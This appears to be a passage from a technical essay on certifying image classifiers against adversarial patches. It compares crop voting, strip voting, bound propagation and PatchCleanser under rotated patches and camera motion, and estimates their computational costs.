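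Turned by 45 degrees, the square is 7.07 pixels across and needs a box at least 8 pixels wide. That box touches up to 17 × 17 = 289 crops, which makes the required lead 578. Certification is then impossible because there are only 529 votes. Rounding 7.07 down to 7 would give 256 crops and a required lead of 512, which a nearly unanimous vote could reach, but the defender would be issuing certificates for a box too small to contain the patch.

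The box slightly overestimates how many crops the patch can affect, because the turned square leaves the corners of the box empty. An exact count gives 265 crops when the square is centred on a point where four pixels meet. If all 529 crops of the clean picture give "van", the patch can turn 265 of them into "bus" and leave 264, which is enough to change the majority vote to "bus".

The table compares three choices of crop, using the 8-pixel box for the turned square. In the last two rows, the blocks wrap around the picture, as Levine and Feizi's do, so a block that runs off the right edge continues at the left.

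| Crops | 5-pixel square | Crops touched, at most | Lead must exceed | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 529 crops, 10 pixels wide | upright | 196 | 392 | 461 (87%) |
| 529 crops, 10 pixels wide | turned 45° | 289 | 578 | impossible |
| 841 crops, 4 pixels wide | upright | 64 | 128 | 485 (58%) |
| 841 crops, 4 pixels wide | turned 45° | 121 | 242 | 542 (64%) |
| 1,024 wrapped blocks, 10 pixels wide | upright | 196 | 392 | 709 (69%) |
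| 1,024 wrapped blocks, 10 pixels wide | turned 45° | 289 | 578 | 802 (78%) |

Small crops tolerate the turn well, but each gives the classifier only 16 pixels. Wrapping adds 495 votes that a patch in the middle of the picture can't affect. But many of these votes come from blocks that join pieces from opposite edges of the picture, which may give the classifier little to recognise.

If the defender samples crops at random, these counts become probabilities. A random 10-pixel crop touches the upright square up to 37% of the time and the box around the turned square up to 55% of the time. Once more than half the crops can contain part of the patch, drawing more crops doesn't help.

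### Lines and diamonds

Full-height strips are much more sensitive to a print's shape than square crops. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that patches 24 pixels wide and 1 tall, or 12 wide and 2 tall, reduce the certified accuracy of strip voting on CIFAR-10 to nearly 0%. Each of these patches covers 24 pixels, one fewer than a 5-by-5 square.

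The counting argument explains the collapse. With strips 4 pixels wide, the 5-pixel square touches 8 of the 32 strips, so the right label must lead by more than 16 votes. The 24-by-1 patch touches 27 strips and requires a lead of more than 54, which is impossible with only 32 votes. The same patch touches only 4 strips when it stands upright, but a camera roll of 30 degrees would make it 13 pixels wide. It would then touch 16 strips, which again rules out a certificate. Square crops of 4 pixels avoid this problem because the patch touches at most 108 of the 841 crops whether it lies flat or stands upright.

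Bound propagation also tolerates changes in patch shape better than strip voting does. Chiang and colleagues trained networks against square patches, then ran the certification procedure for other shapes. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent for patches of 25 pixels. The figure for rectangles is for the worst one, and some rectangles had slightly more than 25 pixels.

| Pictures | Square | Rectangle | Line | Diamond | Parallelogram |
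|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 59.7 | 50.9 | 32.4 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30.3 | 25.1 | 29.0 | 30.1 | 30.7 |

On CIFAR-10, replacing the square patch with a diamond lowers certified accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. The interval calculation depends on which pixels the attacker can change and how strongly the network weights them, and the diamond covers as many pixels as the square. The loss can be larger on handwritten digits, where a line nearly halves certified accuracy. Chiang and colleagues call the transfer between shapes surprisingly good, which is fair for CIFAR-10 but overstates the result for the line on digits.

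The network's training transfers to other patch shapes, but the certificate may not. A certificate for 5-pixel squares doesn't apply to a diamond that extends beyond them, so the defender must run the certification procedure again for each shape. A real print also changes more pixels than the test shapes do. A 5-pixel square turned by 45 degrees touches about 40 pixels, including those it only partly covers.

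### Turning the patch is not turning the camera

In all these calculations, the patch changes shape while the rest of the image stays fixed. This is the right model for an attacker who sticks the panel on crooked. Without the patch, the image still shows the same upright van, so the defender only has to add tilted regions to the certificate.

When the camera rolls by 45 degrees, the panel takes up the same tilted region, but the van tilts in the image too. Every crop now shows something different, including those the panel doesn't touch, so the votes that were supposed to outweigh the attacker's may change even without an attack. A certificate for transformed patches therefore helps with the containment condition, but the clean-frame condition must still be proved at each new view.

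A geometric certificate on a frame that already shows the panel wouldn't fill this gap either. It would prove that the answer stays the same as the camera moves past that pattern, but the attacker could print a different one.

The three constructions below combine published methods into a joint certificate. Their costs are original estimates.

### Patch certificates on a grid of views

The least demanding approach is to produce clean pictures at a series of angles and run an ordinary patch certificate on each. To cover a 5-degree turn with 21 views a quarter of a degree apart, PatchCleanser would have to classify 21 × 666 = 13,986 masked pictures.

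Passing PatchCleanser's test at the grid points proves nothing about the angles between them, because the test records only whether each masked picture gets the right label, not how close the label came to changing. At 1.1 degrees, for example, a tyre may have moved out from behind a mask and changed one of the 666 labels.

The grid is still useful for screening. If the test fails at even one grid point, no proof can show that it passes throughout the range, so the defender can skip a more compute-intensive calculation.

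To close the gaps, the defender would have to certify every masked picture against small pixel changes and use a grid fine enough for those changes to cover all the views between grid points. For a 224-pixel picture with a focal length of 224 pixels, turning the camera by one degree shifts the centre by 3.9 pixels. At an edge between black and white, a shift of 1/255 of a pixel changes the brightness by one level. Limiting the change to one level over a 5-degree range would take at least 2,500 grid points and about 1.7 million certified masked pictures. Certifying one-level changes is already difficult on unmasked ImageNet pictures, as the exposure calculation showed.

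Small pictures are an exception if the software copies the nearest old pixel instead of averaging four, because the picture then changes only when some pixel switches to a new source. For a 32-pixel picture with a 53-degree field of view, a 5-degree turn produces only about 300 different pictures, and the defender can certify all of them. BagCert, the defence proposed in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, certified 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures in 43.2 seconds, so 300 would take little more than a second. However, the proof would cover only a camera that jumps from pixel to pixel, whereas a real lens blends neighbouring points.

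### Free pixels inside the region, bounded pixels outside

Bound propagation can represent both an adversarial patch and a change of viewpoint in a single calculation. The pixels inside the patch region can take any valid value, as in the method of Chiang and colleagues, and each pixel outside it gets the range of values it takes as the camera moves.

The defender repeats the calculation for every position of the region, each time letting the rest of the picture vary over all the views. One of these calculations covers the panel's position and angle together in any given view, so the region doesn't have to follow the panel across the picture. The region only has to be large enough to cover the panel at its largest in those views, plus the blur margin.

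A 5 × 5 pixel region has 28 × 28 = 784 positions in a 32 × 32 picture. Splitting the camera's turn into 50 short ranges of angles would require 39,200 interval calculations, one for each position and range. Simple interval calculations are fast enough to make this feasible, but the intervals become very wide. If each of the 999 pixels outside the region varies by 0.1 as the camera turns, together they contribute four times as much uncertainty as the 25 free pixels. Shorter ranges of angles reduce this, but an edge that crosses a pixel can still change it from black to white.

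The sloping bounds of Durand and colleagues would fit the moving pixels more closely. For a colour picture, however, the free pixels would add 75 unknowns to their verifier, each between 0 and 1. The verifier would have to search this larger space for each of the 784 positions, so this version would lose the speed that makes interval calculations attractive.

Training could make the intervals more useful. Chiang and colleagues train their networks on the certificate itself, adjusting the weights until the lowest possible score for the right label is above the highest possible scores for the others. For a small CIFAR-10 network and 5-pixel square patches, training on every patch position took 45.8 hours and certified 22.0% of the pictures. Training on ten random positions at a time took 0.8 hours and certified 18.6%. The shorter training time made it practical to train a larger network, which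 certified 30.3%.

A joint version could draw a random patch position and a random short range of angles at each training step, then check every combination of position and range after training. It would probably score below 30.3%, because the network that reached that figure only had to withstand patches. Chiang and colleagues also consider their method unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

### A geometric certificate for every masked picture

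The most direct construction uses PatchCleanser. If a geometric verifier shows that, for every pair of masks, the masked image keeps its correct label throughout the range of movement, then every view in the range passes PatchCleanser's test and the two-mask proof applies to each one. The masks stay fixed in the frame while the scene moves behind them, so they must be large enough to cover the panel when it appears largest.

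With 36 masks, the defender needs 666 geometric certificates but can calculate the pixel bounds just once. A mask replaces some pixels with a constant and leaves the others alone, so the bounds for the whole picture can be used with every mask. In the homography tests, calculating the bounds took 31 minutes for a CIFAR-10 photograph, and repeating that 666 times would take about 14 days.

The verifier still has to run on every masked picture. This step took an average of 89 minutes for a traffic sign, so 666 runs would take 988 hours, or about 41 days, for one picture and one kind of movement. The runs are independent, so 666 computers could finish in about an hour and a half. This estimate is rough, partly because none of the traffic signs in the main tests received a certificate, so the average comes from runs that failed or ran out of time. A successful proof could take more or less time.

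Using fewer masks would reduce the computation. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes PatchCleanser with 9 masks, where a certificate requires the right label for all 81 ordered pairs of masks. These pairs produce only 45 different pictures, which would take 67 hours at the same rate. But for a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel picture, the masks would have to be 96 pixels wide instead of 64, and two of them could hide more than a third of the picture.

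A defender who will accept a guaranteed warning instead of the right answer needs only the 36 single-mask pictures, which take about 53 hours.

The certificate requires all 666 proofs to succeed, which is a bigger obstacle than computing time. For turns of up to 5 degrees, the verifier certified 7% of unmasked CIFAR-10 photographs, and masked photographs show less of the object.

Better training might raise that figure. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training* reports that a classifier struggles most when the masks cover the object of interest, which random training masks don't always do. Its method, Greedy Cutout, selects the training masks instead of placing them at random, and it improved certified accuracy on several datasets. For a joint certificate, the training images would also have to show the object from different viewpoints, and the network would have to be small enough for the verifier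 to handle.

### Certifying votes instead of masks

Voting defences could provide a joint certificate with fewer proofs. The defender would run the geometric verifier on each strip separately and count those whose label stays correct throughout the range. Suppose N of T strips pass, and the panel can touch at most Δ strips at any view. At least N − Δ strips then vote for the right label, and at most T − N + Δ vote for any other, so the answer is safe if

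N > T/2 + Δ.

An upright 5-pixel square touches 8 of the 32 strips, which are each 4 pixels wide, so 25 strips must pass. If the square may appear at any angle, it fits in an 8-pixel box that touches 11 strips, so 28 must pass. Depending on its position on the pixel grid, the rotated square can reach a ninth column, which raises the required number to 29.

This takes 32 geometric certificates instead of 666, and a few may fail. Each proof should also be easier for a network of the same size, because seven-eighths of the picture is hidden and can't vary. A wide, thin print would still defeat strip voting, and the classifier would still have to recognise a van from a strip 4 pixels wide.

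### Several movements at once

A real camera turns, rolls and moves forward at the same time. Separate certificates for each movement don't cover the combination, for the same reason as before. The formulas of Durand and colleagues can include all six movements (three rotations and three shifts), but their main tests change one at a time. A verifier might split a 5-degree turn into five parts to tighten the bounds. Splitting all six movements this way gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and checking each one for 666 masked pictures takes more than 10 million proofs.

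For camera shifts, the homography also depends on the camera's starting pose, so Durand and colleagues' full formula has twelve parameters, six for the movement and six for the starting pose. An engineer who doesn't know the starting height or tilt exactly has to let those vary as well.

All these certificates cover images that software computes from one clean frame. Even without a patch, a real frame would differ slightly from the computed image because of sensor noise and resampling, even if the scene is flat and the lens correction is perfect. The defender can allow for this by widening each pixel's bounds by a fixed amount on both sides, which would also cover a small exposure shift. Wider bounds make every proof harder, and the traffic-sign networks in the homography tests already failed without them.
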